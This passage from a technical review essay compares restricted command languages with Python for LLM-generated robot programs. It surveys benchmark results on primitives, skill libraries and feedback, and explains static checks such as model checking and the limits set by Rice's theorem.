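In *Preliminary Study of DSL Code Generation for Robotics with LLMs*, Tagliaferro, Lestingi and Rossi (2026) had a compressed version of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, write 60 LIrAs programs, using four scenarios, five ways of describing the language, and zero, one or two examples. An expert scored each program on 14 questions. The model nearly always numbered the steps in ascending order, but it never used the numbers to synchronise the participants correctly. It had apparently reproduced the format of a numbered list without the meaning that LIrAs gives the numbers. Adding examples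 improved the average score under every description. When the prompt contained the formal grammar and no examples, the model sometimes just repeated the grammar.

The study had no Python condition, and a model this weak might have failed to synchronise the participants in Python too. Still, the error shows that when a construct in a new language resembles a familiar one, a model may use it with the familiar meaning, and a parser will not catch the mistake.

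Industrial robot languages are a middle case, because they are old and widely used but companies keep most of the code private. *Utilizing LLMs for Industrial Process Automation* describes an experiment with RAPID, one such language, at a German manufacturer. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B the company's coding rules, a few examples and an existing movement routine to edit. They tested 1,720 routines with ten attempts each and checked the results with a validator built on the company's rules.

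| Edit | At least one of ten attempts correct | All ten correct |
|---|---|---|
| Change an argument, such as the speed | 99.36% | 74.13% |
| Add a movement at an offset | 91.97% | 39.88% |
| Reverse the routine | 83.72% | 52.85% |

The researchers report the first column as the model's accuracy, which is reasonable only because their validator could pick out a correct attempt. The second column is closer to what an engineer without a validator would experience. Many of the errors in reversing a routine involved a company rule that the robot must make an intermediate movement when leaving its home position but not when returning to it. A model could break that rule just as easily in Python. The company's developers doubted that automating such simple edits by any method would save them much time.

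All three studies fit the familiarity argument, but only Delgado and colleagues compared the unfamiliar language with Python.

### A language of twelve commands

*An LLM-powered Natural-to-Robotic Language Translation Framework with Correctness Guarantees* argues for the small language. Its framework, NRTrans, uses the robot skill language mentioned earlier, which has twelve commands and no loops or conditions. A compiler checks each program and returns any errors to the model. The researchers compared NRTrans with ProgPrompt, a 2023 method that gives the model the available functions and objects as Python code and asks for a Python program. They used 25 tasks and five models: two small Gemma 2 models, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

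NRTrans led by 53.6 percentage points on success rate and by 9.6 points on accuracy. A program counted as a success if it compiled and had the standard format that the robot's software could run automatically. It counted as accurate if it would do what the user had asked, ignoring the robot's location and pose. Most of the advantage was therefore in format. With ProgPrompt, GPT-4o and Gemini had the lowest success rates but high accuracy, because they often wrote the right steps in the wrong format, such as a class where the software expected a function. More tolerant software could have run many of those programs.

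The smaller lead in accuracy came entirely from the two Gemma models. Five models each wrote programs for 25 tasks, which makes 125 programs per method, so the 9.6-point lead is 12 programs. The researchers report a 30-point lead for the Gemma models, which is 15 of their 50 programs. The three larger models must then have written three fewer accurate programs in the small language than in Python. That difference, out of 75 programs, is too small to show that Python was better for them, but the small language did not help them.

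NRTrans also shows how unfamiliarity with a language affects a model's programs. When GPT-4o had only the rules of the language and no examples, 12 of its 25 programs compiled at the first attempt. With one example for each command, 24 did. Repairs based on the compiler's errors raised the number that compiled without examples from 12 to 23, but only 17 of those 25 programs did what the user had asked, compared with 21 when the prompt contained examples. Compiler errors can help a model correct invalid commands, but they don't identify valid commands that are wrong for the task.

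### VeBot

The largest reported advantage for a small language comes from the same research group. *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs* (Nie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeBot, built for a wheeled home robot with an arm. Its Robot Control Language (RCL) has commands for moving, grasping, listing visible objects and talking to the user. Unlike NRTrans's language, RCL also has variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops. These follow Python's grammar, so a model that can write Python can already write much of RCL.

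This RCL program, written for illustration, fetches a bottle from another room:

```
slam;
goto 1, 4, 90;
items = get_objects;
if "bottle" in items:
    approach "bottle";
    grasp "bottle";
goto 0, 0, 0;
```

The first line starts SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), the software that builds a map while estimating the robot's position on it. The three numbers after `goto` are two coordinates and the direction the robot should face.

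Before the robot moves, VeBot's compiler makes three checks:

| Check | What the compiler examines | An error it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical | Each word, number and symbol on its own | `2items`, a name that starts with a digit |
| Syntactic | How they combine into statements | `goto 1, 4;`, which lacks the direction |
| Semantic | The order of commands, the definition of variables, and the type and range of each argument | `goto` in a program that has not started SLAM |

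When the compiler finds an error, it skips the faulty piece and carries on, so the model receives all the detected errors together, each with a line number, the faulty code and the cause. The model then writes a corrected program.

The compiler next turns the program into a control-flow graph. Each node holds instructions that always run in sequence, and arrows point to the nodes that can run next. In the example, the first three lines form one node. At the `if`, the program continues either to the node with `approach` and `grasp` or straight to the last line.

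A second checker, the run-time verifier, follows this graph while the robot works. It keeps a record of the robot's position, the state of the gripper, the map so far and the objects the cameras have detected. For each instruction it compares the command's requirements with this record. A movement must not cause a collision, and an object to be grasped must be within the arm's reach. There are three possible results:

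- If the instruction passes, the verifier adds it to a list of approved instructions and updates the record with the expected effect.
- If the instruction leads into an area that the robot has not mapped, the verifier cannot judge it. It adds a different movement instead, to the nearest reachable point on the known map, and checks the original instruction again once the robot has arrived and extended the map.
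- If the instruction would fail, the verifier stops and sends the reason to the model, which rewrites the rest of the program.

The verifier also pauses at a branch when it cannot yet determine which way the program will go. VeBot then compiles the approved instructions into Python, the robot executes them, and the verifier continues with the new information.

Suppose that the point (1, 4) lies outside the known map when the example program starts. The verifier approves `slam` and sends the robot to the nearest reachable point. From there the sensors can cover the rest of the route, so the verifier approves `goto` and `get_objects`. It then pauses at the `if`, because the contents of `items` are unknown until the robot has looked. If there is a bottle, the verifier checks `approach` and `grasp`. Before the program reaches its last line, somebody may have pushed a chair across the only route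 back. In that case, the verifier reports that the robot cannot reach (0, 0), and the model has to find another way to finish.

The verifier approves several instructions at a time on the assumption that each will have its expected effect, so approved instructions can still fail, for example if an obstacle moves after the check. Nie and colleagues leave repeated checking in changing surroundings to future work.

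VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of 35 simulated household tasks with each of five models: Qwen models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-4o. The tasks ranged from placing a cube on a table to vague requests such as "I am thirsty". Three methods in which the model wrote Python all stayed below 60%. The first, *Code as Policies*, runs the program once without repair. The second adds repair using Python's own error messages. In the third, ProgPrompt, the model also writes assertions, which check a condition during the run and raise an error if it is false. ProgPrompt with GPT-4o had the best result of the three, at 57%.

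Nie and colleagues then ran 15 tasks on a real robot in a single room. These are the numbers of successes:

| Model | *Code as Policies* | With repair | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 3 | 5 | 5 | 12 |
| Qwen-14B | 4 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| Qwen-32B | 5 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 7 | 8 | 14 |

The smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, succeeded on more tasks with VeBot than GPT-4o did with any of the Python methods. This result is useful whatever the cause, because a household robot can run a model of that size locally.

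### The missing comparison

VeBot differs from the Python methods in more than its language. None of the Python methods had a run-time verifier or error messages written for a language model. When a program sends the robot into an unmapped area, VeBot's verifier adds the exploratory movement without any correction from the model, while a Python program with the same `goto` may fail. The functions available in Python may also have differed from RCL's commands. Nie and colleagues show a faulty Python program that calls functions much like those commands, but they don't list everything the Python programs could call.

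The definition of success also favours the verifier. A task counted as successful if the program ran without errors or run-time failures, with up to five rounds of repair for every method except plain *Code as Policies*. VeBot checks for exactly these problems before they happen. A robot that responded to "I am thirsty" by driving safely to the wrong room would count as a success. The gap between programs that pass such checks and programs that do the right thing can be large. In NRTrans, when GPT-4o worked without examples, 23 programs compiled but only 17 were accurate.

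The experiment covers two of the four combinations needed to separate the language from the checking:

| | Python's own errors, or no feedback | Tailored errors and run-time verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Below 60% | Not tested |
| RCL | Not tested | Above 88% |

The most important missing condition is Python with the same verifier, much of which would be easy to build. Engineers could put the same checks inside the Python functions, so that `goto(3, 2, 0)` compares its target with the map before the robot moves and raises an error such as "(3, 2) is not reachable" if the check fails. They could also prevent the function from running before SLAM has started, and make it explore when the target lies off the map. Approving several instructions in advance would be harder, because the next robot call in a general Python program can depend on almost any computation. But checking each movement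 immediately before it happens doesn't require predicting the next call.

Other results give some idea of what this condition might show. The wording of error messages probably matters little. In a test with the smallest Gemma model, 23 of 25 programs compiled with NRTrans's tailored messages, and 22 compiled with a parser generator's standard messages. On VeBot's real tasks, repair with Python's own error messages gave plain *Code as Policies* one to three more successes.

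Syntax is also unlikely to explain most of the gap, at least for GPT-4o. Almost all of the Python in the study by Delgado and colleagues was well-formed, yet GPT-4o failed nine of VeBot's 15 real tasks when given one attempt in Python. Some of these failures may have been wrong names or arguments, since robot functions are less familiar than ordinary Python. The rest would be valid commands that were impossible in the room, which RCL's grammar also accepts. The verifier therefore probably accounts for more of VeBot's advantage than the language does, though only testing the missing condition could confirm this.

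### Results with newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 to 2025, and models have since become much better at writing code. The survey by Li and colleagues covers systems built on 2026 models, including RHO, whose coding agents revise each program over many rounds of testing. RHO's developers compared several forms of program on Robosuite, a set of simulated tasks for robot arms. Python programs succeeded in 70.00% of trials when split across several files and in 63.86% when kept in one file. Behaviour trees succeeded in 33.86%, and finite-state machines, which move between a fixed set of states, succeeded in 18.14%.

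These are the largest differences in Python's favour in any of the robot experiments, but they don't isolate the effect of the language either. The developers used different models for the behaviour trees and state machines than for the Python programs. A coding agent also has more practice at revising Python files than trees, so the long development process may have widened the gap.

Small models can still do well in a restricted language with enough guidance from prompts or training examples. Li and colleagues describe a system that accepts only behaviour trees built from the skills and operators available on a particular robot. With a locally run model, it completed 30 of 60 tasks, and 50 when the prompt also included templates for combining the skills. BTGenBot-2 learned from training examples instead.

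The size of the model probably matters more to a designer than which language is easier in general. A small model that has to run on the robot makes enough errors of form that a short list of commands helps, provided the prompt or training data contains examples of each command. A large model makes few such errors in Python, and none of these experiments shows that a small language improves its choice of actions. A designer would need another reason to restrict a large model's language, such as allowing checks that are impractical on general Python.

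## What does a narrow set of commands put out of reach?

A robot program can fail at a task because its language cannot express the necessary steps, or because one of those steps has no primitive to carry it out. Two hypothetical additions to the bottle task show the difference.

Suppose that the crate can carry at most 6 kg and the robot should load it as fully as possible. Engineers supply one more primitive, `weight(thing)`, which looks up a bottle's weight. A Python program can then try every combination of bottles:

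```python
from itertools import combinations

bottles = find("bottle", "table")

def load(group):
    return sum(weight(b) for b in group)

options = [group for n in range(len(bottles) + 1)
                 for group in combinations(bottles, n)
                 if load(group) <= 6.0]
best = max(options, key=load)
```

Twelve bottles have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second. The robot can lift every bottle and look up every weight, but the toy language cannot add weights, compare totals or store a combination, so no program written in it can solve this task.

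Now suppose the robot must lower each bottle until it touches the bottom of the crate, without pressing harder than 2 newtons. None of the primitives measures force, and `place_in` gives the program no control over the descent. Writing the program in general Python wouldn't help, because it would still have no force reading to use. The engineers would have to add a command that measures force and another that makes small downward movements.

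Both problems occur in real systems. Fu and colleagues told a mobile robot to "take the elevator downstairs". The robot stood at an angle to the wall, so the program had to calculate which direction to push the button. It used a routine from the scientific library SciPy to fit a plane to the points the depth camera had measured on the wall, then found the direction perpendicular to that plane. The robot had no primitive for this, and a language without arithmetic or libraries would have needed one.

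Chu and colleagues describe the opposite case, in a simulated kitchen. Their agent could write any program, but the gripper could only open or close. While the robot carried a drinking straw across the room, the fingers kept closing, and the gap between them shrank from 14 mm to 1 mm. The agent could measure the gap, but it had no command for a gentler grip.

A restricted language is less limiting when the model chooses each call after seeing the result of the last one, because the model can do the arithmetic itself between calls. It could read the twelve weights, work out a good combination and then name those bottles one by one. This doesn't help when the program is fixed before it runs, or when the robot has to react faster than the model can answer.

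### The same tasks with higher and lower primitives

Engineers who supply a high-level primitive have already done part of the task. In *CaP-X*, Fu and colleagues used a benchmark called CaP-Bench to measure how much this helps. Its seven core tasks, all in simulation, are lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, wiping up a spill, fitting a nut over a peg, re-stacking cubes, lifting a pot with two arms, and passing a hammer from one arm to the other. Twelve models wrote Python programs for these tasks. In the benchmark's four single-turn tiers, the model writes one program and cannot correct it. Each task had 100 trials per tier.

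| Tier | Primitives | Where object positions come from | Usage examples for the primitives |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | High-level | The simulator's exact state | No |
| S2 | High-level | Camera images | No |
| S3 | Low-level | Camera images | Yes |
| S4 | Low-level | Camera images | No |

Average success rose at every step from S4 up to S1. But S1 differs from S2 only in perception, and S3 differs from S4 only in the usage examples. S2 and S4 are the only pair that differs in primitives alone, and the models did better with the high-level primitives of S2. Programs that used low-level primitives crashed more often, but Fu and colleagues found that crashes explained only part of the gap. Other programs ran to the end and still failed the task.

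For comparison, seven of the researchers, each with at least two years of robot programming experience, wrote their own programs with the same primitives. Their programs succeeded in 88.5% of trials, and no model matched this at S4. However, the researchers could debug their programs, while the models had a single attempt. The 88.5% figure also seems to leave out re-stacking, which the models did not attempt in the single-turn tiers. The human results that Chu and colleagues list at S4 average 82.6% across all seven tasks, but exactly 88.5% without re-stacking, where the human program succeeded in only 47% of trials.

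### The cap on expressiveness

Fu and colleagues also argue that high-level primitives limit what a program can express, because each one hides choices that the program might need to make. For instance, the primitive `sample_grasp_pose` returns a single position and orientation for the gripper. In one re-stacking attempt, it returned a point close to the robot's base, and the program used it. The low-level grasp planner instead returns many scored candidates. One program chose the best-scoring candidate that approached from above, on the grounds that grasps from the side are less reliable on a table.

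Another low-level program defined its own chain of fallbacks for finding a spill. It prompted one vision model to point at the "brown spill" and passed that point to a second model, which traced the outline. If the first model found nothing, the program prompted the second for a "stain", and then for "brown liquid". With a fixed primitive such as `find_spill`, the program could not change the method when it failed.

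The programs in these examples could not be written with high-level primitives, but the examples don't show any task that failed for that reason. On CaP-Bench, high-level primitives gave the best average results, presumably because they suited the tasks. To measure how much the primitives limit what a robot can do, researchers would need to test them on tasks that their designers had not planned for.

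### Feedback and home-made primitives

A model can recover some of what high-level primitives provide if it can run a program, look at the result and write another. CaP-Bench tests this with four multi-turn tiers. In M1, the model receives the program's printed output and error messages. M2 adds camera images. M3 replaces the images with a separate vision-language model's text description of what has changed in the scene. All three tiers provide high-level primitives. M4 keeps the text descriptions but provides the low-level primitives and usage examples of S3.

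Error messages and printed output helped most models. Raw images made the results worse than in M1, while text descriptions improved them. With Gemini 3 Pro, the low-level primitives of M4 clearly outperformed the high-level primitives of S2 and could match those of M3. So feedback made up for the missing primitives, at least for this model, the only one that Fu and colleagues report for M4. The comparison with M3 slightly favours the low-level primitives, because only M4 includes usage examples, which helped almost every model in the single-turn tiers.

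When the models had only low-level primitives, they kept writing the same helper functions, for example to filter grasps. Fu and colleagues collected the successful S3 programs from all twelve models, and Gemini 3 Pro picked out the recurring functions that were not specific to one task. Nine of these became a library in CaP-Agent0, which also uses M4's feedback and combines answers from several models at once. CaP-Agent0 equalled or beat the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The library gives models a higher-level vocabulary, but they can still use the low-level primitives when a helper function doesn't fit.

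Functions that models write themselves can be faulty. In work on a real robot, Fu and colleagues supplied functions for converting between coordinate systems. When they left these functions out, the models almost always wrote their own and sometimes got them wrong.

### Fitting a nut without a force sensor

OpenRUA gives its coding agent a nearly minimal vocabulary of six starter scripts, for jobs such as saving a camera image or sending the arm along a path. The agent could run these, change them or ignore them. On CaP-Bench it ran the script for moving the gripper to a chosen position in only 3% of trials, but it read the script's source without running it in another 41%. Across CaP-Bench and LIBERO-PRO, a second benchmark, it wrote its own motion-control code in 96% of 1,500 trials.

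The agent had no motion planner for the two-arm lift. It wrote the equations that relate joint angles to gripper positions, and a function, `move_both`, that sends targets to both arms before waiting for either to finish. The arms could then lift the pot together, which they could not do with a command that finishes moving one arm before starting the other.

With Claude Opus 5, the agent succeeded in 99.0% of CaP-Bench trials. Chu and colleagues compare this with published results for other systems, all of which used CaP-Bench's low-level primitives. In both RHO and ASPIRE, coding agents develop programs or skills before the test.

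| Task | Human programs | CaP-Agent0 | RHO | ASPIRE | OpenRUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a cube | 93% | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| Stack cubes | 73% | 98% | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| Wipe a spill | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Fit a nut over a peg | 80% | 0% | 1% | 9% | 100% |
| Re-stack cubes | 47% | 89% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Lift a pot with two arms | 94% | 74% | 53% | 71% | 99% |
| Hand over a hammer | 91% | 20% | 86% | 92% | 94% |
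| Average | 82.6% | 68.3% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 99.0% |

OpenRUA leads ASPIRE by 18 points, and 13 of them come from the nut task. Chu and colleagues attribute the low scores on this task to a missing primitive. CaP-Bench's simulated interface has no force reading, while OpenRUA's agent could read the force sensor in the robot's wrist. In the example they publish, the agent's program pushes the nut down in seven steps and reads the force after each.

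But the human programs had no force reading either, and they fitted the nut in 80% of trials. The task could therefore be done with CaP-Bench's primitives, and the other systems failed mainly because of how their agents used them. The published example also gives little sign that the force reading made the difference, since the sensor registered no sideways force for the program to correct. Careful measurement may have mattered more. The agent located the nut from two cameras, estimated that its handle was 30.4 mm wide, and checked after the grasp that the gap between the fingers was 30.35 mm.

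OpenRUA also used a newer model and allowed up to 500 turns per trial, and Chu and colleagues did not rerun the other systems. They state that their comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface. It shows that a current model can do these tasks with almost no ready-made primitives, but not that such primitives limited the older systems.

### What the supplied primitives were doing

Chu and colleagues suggest that custom primitives and prescribed workflows compensate for the model's limits, and that robot control itself doesn't require them. If so, a weaker model should do much worse without them.

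It did. On LIBERO-PRO, where object positions or instructions differ from those in the original tasks, OpenRUA succeeded in 87.0% of trials with Opus 5. For one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, LIBERO-10, Chu and colleagues also tested other models with the same workspace:

| Model | Success | Solved within 100 turns | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.0% | 1% | $93.30 |
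| Claude Opus 5 | 72.5% | 50% | $18.90 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 75.0% | 61% | $11.20 |

Sonnet 5 is the cheapest of the three per token, but its attempts were long and mostly failed. It used all 500 turns in 22% of trials, and none of those succeeded. Nobody tested Sonnet 5 with high-level primitives on the same tasks, so its low score is consistent with the argument but doesn't show that such primitives would have raised it.

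Supplied skills still helped, even compared with a strong model, on 50 tasks from RoboCasa365, a kitchen benchmark for a robot on wheels. OpenRUA with Opus 5 succeeded in 39.4% of trials. Harness VLA, which gives a coding agent a trained policy to call, reached 57.1% with an older model, though it could also practise beforehand and query the benchmark's success test. Harness VLA led by 61.0% to 26.3% on the kinds of multi-step task its policy was trained on, but OpenRUA led by 28.1% to 13.8% on other multi-step tasks. The trained policy therefore extended what the agent could do only on tasks like those it was trained on.

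OpenRUA's failures in the kitchen suggest that primitives can also handle undocumented behaviour that an agent would otherwise have to work around itself. In 125 of the 302 failed trials that Chu and colleagues analysed, the agent used up its budget dealing with such behaviour in the robot or the kitchen. For example, the robot's base had no brake and slid when the arm pushed against something, so the agent had to write code that held it in place. An engineer who knows about the missing brake can put that code into a primitive once, for every later program to use.

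### When the commands are learned skills

*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) tests four agents on the same 100 LIBERO-PRO tasks with and without a library of skills. Some skills run a vision-language-action model, others locate objects, and others are written advice on planning or recovery. Without skills, the agents have native controls, about a dozen calls that move the gripper to given coordinates, open and close it, and measure the depth at a chosen pixel.

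| Agent | Native controls only | Selected skills only | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11% | 63% | +52 |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 62% | +19 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 44% | 64% | +20 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92% | 61% | −31 |

With skills, all four agents finished within three points of each other, so the result depended largely on the skills rather than the agent's own ability. A third condition gave GPT-6 Astra native controls, a shell, Python and the skills, and let it choose which to use. It succeeded on 85% of the tasks. The seven-point difference between this and 92% could be chance, since there were 100 tasks and each was run only once.

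The skills saved time. GPT-6 Astra averaged 20.5 minutes per task with native controls, 3.4 with skills only and 18.1 when it could choose between them.

A command that does too much can prevent a correction. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol had to put a wine bottle on top of a drawer unit, and its only action skill was a complete pick-and-place operation. It named the bottle correctly, but the underlying policy handled a bowl instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried once more with the same result and reported that the skill had grasped the wrong object. It had no smaller command for moving the gripper to the bottle.

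The researchers also gave the same agent a set of ten skills modelled on Harness VLA. In this set, a learned policy attempted only the grasp, and separate commands moved the arm, turned the wrist and closed the gripper. On the bottle task, the policy left the gripper open, so the agent closed it with a command, lifted the bottle and completed the task. The table compares the two sets of skills across the 100 tasks, 25 for each type of change from the original benchmark.

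| What changed | Selected skills | Skills modelled on Harness VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the instruction | 92% | 92% |
| Objects | 84% | 56% |
| The task itself | 40% | 80% |
| Positions of objects, swapped | 36% | 80% |
| All tasks | 63% | 77% |

This comparison comes closer than CaP-Bench to measuring the limit on expressiveness. The selected skills worked well while the task and the layout stayed the same, but failed in most trials when either changed. The set with smaller commands worked much better under those changes, but needed about 15 actions per task, compared with two or three for the selected skills. The sets also differed in their written advice and learned policies, so the size of the commands may not explain the whole difference.

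### Does restriction help weak models and cost strong ones?

The results from *Embodied Skill Bench* seem to support this, but "weak" and "strong" only have a meaning here relative to a particular set of commands. If a set leads to about the same success rate c whichever agent uses it, and an agent succeeds at rate a without it, then:

```
change from restriction = c − a
```

For the selected skills, c was between 61% and 64%. Any agent that does worse than this with native controls should gain from them. Claude Opus 5, which is not a weak model, gained 20 points. With the skills modelled on Harness VLA, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 77%, so the break-even point for that set is probably higher.

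Some models are too weak to use the commands they are given. Fu and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with the high-level commands of S2. It lifted a cube in 25% of trials and stacked two cubes in 4%. In one stacking program, it moved the gripper to the right place and opened it without ever having picked up the cube. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding programs that succeeded in simulation. Its success rate rose to 80% for lifting and 44% for stacking, with the same commands and language.

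Strong models don't always benefit from more freedom, either. *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) let agents control simulated robots in any way they chose, including by training a policy. The best agent, again GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on 33.6% of 456 tasks selected for difficulty when it had only the robot's sensors and usually no second attempt. Weaker agents were much more likely to fail before making the necessary contact with an object. A ready-made grasping command might help at that stage, but the exam did not test this.

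Most of this evidence concerns vocabulary, and very little of it concerns language:

| Comparison | Language | Vocabulary | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaP-Bench, S2 and S4 | Python in both | High-level or low-level primitives | Nothing by design |
| CaP-Bench, M3 and M4 | Python in both | High-level or low-level primitives | Usage examples |
| *Embodied Skill Bench*, native controls and selected skills | Individual calls in both | Small movements or complete skills | Learned policies and written advice |
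| OpenRUA and ASPIRE | Python, with a terminal in OpenRUA | Robot's native interface or CaP-Bench primitives | Model, preparation and number of turns |
| RHO's forms of program | Python, behaviour trees or state machines | Primitives from CaP-Bench | Different models for trees and state machines |

Of these comparisons, only the one in *RHO* (2026), which the survey by Li and colleagues describes, was designed to vary the form of the program. *RHO* reports 100 trials per task, so over the seven tasks Python in several files had 43 more successes in 700 trials than Python in one file. Both versions can express the same programs, so that gap concerns how the code is organised. Behaviour trees had 210 fewer successes than the single file, a much larger gap, but the model also changed, which could account for some or even most of the difference.

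The best evidence on language comes from a condition in *Embodied Skill Bench* that was not designed to test it. GPT-6 Astra reached its 92% there without Python or a shell, making only one movement call per response, which is about as restricted as a language can be. On the LIBERO-10 tasks it succeeded in 70.8% of cases this way, and Chu and colleagues report 69.0% for the same model with a terminal. The two studies changed the tasks in different ways, and the first figure covers only 24 cases, but there is no sign that this model needed a programming language. Losing the small movements lowered its score by 31 points.

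Claude Opus 5 may be different. It succeeded on 44% of tasks with individual calls, far below its 87.0% on LIBERO-PRO with a terminal. With the terminal, it often wrote code to enlarge parts of an image or calculate positions from depth data, which could explain some of the gap. It also had sharper images in that setup and was probably allowed more actions.

In Chu and colleagues' experiments, the simulation paused while the model was thinking, so a model that worked one call at a time was not penalized for being slow. *Embodied First Exam* includes 54 tasks in which the simulation keeps running. GPT-6 Astra solved 17 of them, compared with 23 when the simulation was paused for it. Wang and colleagues found that agents mostly made individual calls when the simulation waited for them and wrote programs when it did not. Even hand-written programs were not enough in a soccer task, where the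 only agents that won had used a graphics processor to train a policy.

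## What can be established about a program before it runs?

Before the arm moves, an engineer can establish a good deal about a program in the toy language and much less about an arbitrary program in general Python. Here is the toy program for the bottle task again, with lower limits of eight bottles and two attempts at each:

```
for c in find(crate, floor) max 1 {
  for b in find(bottle, table) max 8 {
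    try 2 {
      clear(60);
      pick(b);
    } then {
      clear(60);
      place_in(c);
    }
  }
}
```

### From syntax to forbidden states

The simplest static check is parsing, which catches errors such as a missing bracket. Python does this too, because it parses a whole file before running the first line. The next check compares each argument with the command table. It rejects `pick(c)`, which tries to pick up the crate, and `max 50`, which sets the cap too high. Python would catch the mistake in `pick(crate)` only when the call runs, unless the engineers add type annotations and a separate tool to check them.

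A check on the order of commands can enforce part of the one-metre rule, namely that a successful `clear` comes directly before every movement. The checker steps through the program and tracks whether the clearance is fresh or stale and whether the gripper is empty or holding a bottle. The clearance becomes fresh when `clear` succeeds and stale after any movement.

| Next call | Clearance | Gripper | Allowed? |
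|---|---|---|---|
| `clear(60)` in the first block | Stale | Empty | Yes |
| `pick(b)` | Fresh | Empty | Yes |
| `clear(60)` in the `then` block | Stale | Holding a bottle | Yes |
| `place_in(c)` | Fresh | Holding a bottle | Yes |

After `place_in`, the clearance is stale and the gripper is empty, as at the start. The same is true after two failed attempts, provided that a failed `pick` leaves the gripper empty. Every pass through the loop therefore starts in the same state, so checking one pass is enough for any number of bottles. If the model had left out the second `clear`, the checker would reach `place_in` with a stale clearance and reject the program. A test run would reveal that omission only if somebody walked up between the grasp and the placing. VeBot's compiler, described earlier, makes checks of this kind on syntax, arguments and order.

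The caps also limit how long the arm can move. Suppose that `pick` takes at most 12 seconds and `place_in` at most 10. Eight bottles with two attempts each then give:

```
8 × 2 × (12 + 10) = 352 seconds
```

A checker that takes into account that the `then` block runs at most once per bottle can lower this limit to 8 × (2 × 12 + 10) = 272 seconds. Both limits are correct, but the second is tighter because it uses more of the program's structure. Waiting adds at most three `clear` calls per bottle, or 8 × 3 × 60 = 1,440 seconds, so the whole program ends within 1,712 seconds plus the time for two `find` calls.

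The 12 and 10 seconds are time limits that engineers have to build into the primitives, because they cannot be derived from the program's text. If `pick` can keep trying indefinitely, the calculation does not hold. The Python version has no maximum running time even if every primitive has a time limit, because its loop `while person_distance() < 1.0` continues for as long as somebody stands beside the table.

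The strongest of these checks determines whether the program can ever reach a forbidden state. At any moment, one of four calls is under way, for one of eight bottles, on the first or second attempt, with the gripper empty or full and the clearance fresh or stale. That makes 4 × 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 256 combinations. A model checker, a tool that searches all the states a system can reach, can go through them in a fraction of a second. If it finds a forbidden state, it returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps leading to that state.

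If the model also includes a person who is either near or not, and who may arrive or leave at any moment, there are 512 combinations, and the search finds a counterexample to the one-metre rule. In it, `clear` succeeds, `pick` begins, and then the person steps up to the table. This is the fault described earlier in the Python program, and the model checker finds it without a robot.

### Rice's theorem

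Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits what any tool can establish about Python programs before they run. The theorem concerns the function a program computes from inputs to outputs. For a robot program, the inputs are sensor readings and the outputs are commands to the robot. The function is undefined for any input on which the program runs forever. If some of the functions that programs compute have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every Python program whether its function has that property.

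The proof works by turning the question into another one. Suppose that a checker could tell, for every Python program, whether it ever calls `pick`. An engineer could then give it this program:

```python
run(other_program, data)
pick(bottle)
```

The first line runs some other program that makes no robot calls. The second line runs only if that program finishes, so a checker that could always determine whether `pick` is called could also determine whether the other program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same construction works for other properties of behaviour.

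Some properties of a program's text are easy to decide, such as whether it contains the word `while`. *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) describes two ways of responding to the theorem: study decidable properties of how programs are written, or study their behaviour and accept that there won't always be an answer. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) cautions that the theorem concerns all programs at once and does not rule out an answer in particular cases. The Python bottle program, for example, is simple enough for an engineer to analyse by hand.

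A real computer has finite memory and therefore a finite number of states, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it. This is little help in practice because one gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of 8 billion possible contents, and no model checker can search them all.

A conservative checker avoids the problem by accepting a program only when it can prove the property. It never accepts an unsafe program if its rules are right, but it rejects some safe ones. Many such checkers use abstract interpretation, which *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) describes as giving each program a decidable approximation of behaviour that is often undecidable. Tracking only "fresh" or "stale" was such an approximation, since it ignored where the person was.

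This program is safe, but a conservative checker would probably reject it:

```python
n = len(find("bottle", "table"))
if n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1:
    pick(crate)
```

Suppose a program makes the robot pick up a crate only if n × (n + 1) is odd, where n is a whole number. One of two consecutive whole numbers is always even, so their product is even and the robot never picks up the crate. A checker that can't apply this arithmetic must assume that the branch can run. If picking up the crate is forbidden, it will reject the program even though the program is safe. Rejecting a safe program is less of a problem when a language model writes the code than in ordinary software, because the harness can return the reason to the model and request a simpler version.

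### What makes Python hard to check

Ordinary Python features defeat even modest checks. Each of these lines, written for illustration, hides something from a checker that reads the text:

```python
wait_until_clear = lambda: None
action = getattr(robot, "pi" + "ck")
exec(open("plan.txt").read())
```

The first line redefines `wait_until_clear` as a function that does nothing. Later calls to it look the same, so a check that looks for the name before each movement would still pass. The second line assembles the name of a robot function from two pieces, so a search for `pick` finds nothing. The third runs whatever text the file contains at that moment, and that text may not exist yet when the program is checked. Importing a library can also run code and replace existing functions.

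A checker can deal with all this by rejecting programs that use these constructs. The Python bottle program uses none of them, and few robot programs should need them. The reduced Python of Bai and colleagues, for instance, has no imports, classes or lambdas. An engineer can therefore get static guarantees without inventing a language, although the programs that a conservative Python checker accepts are in effect a restricted language. If the engineer writes down the rules of that language in advance, the prompt can include them, and the model doesn't have to infer them from rejections.

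### A short command list is not enough

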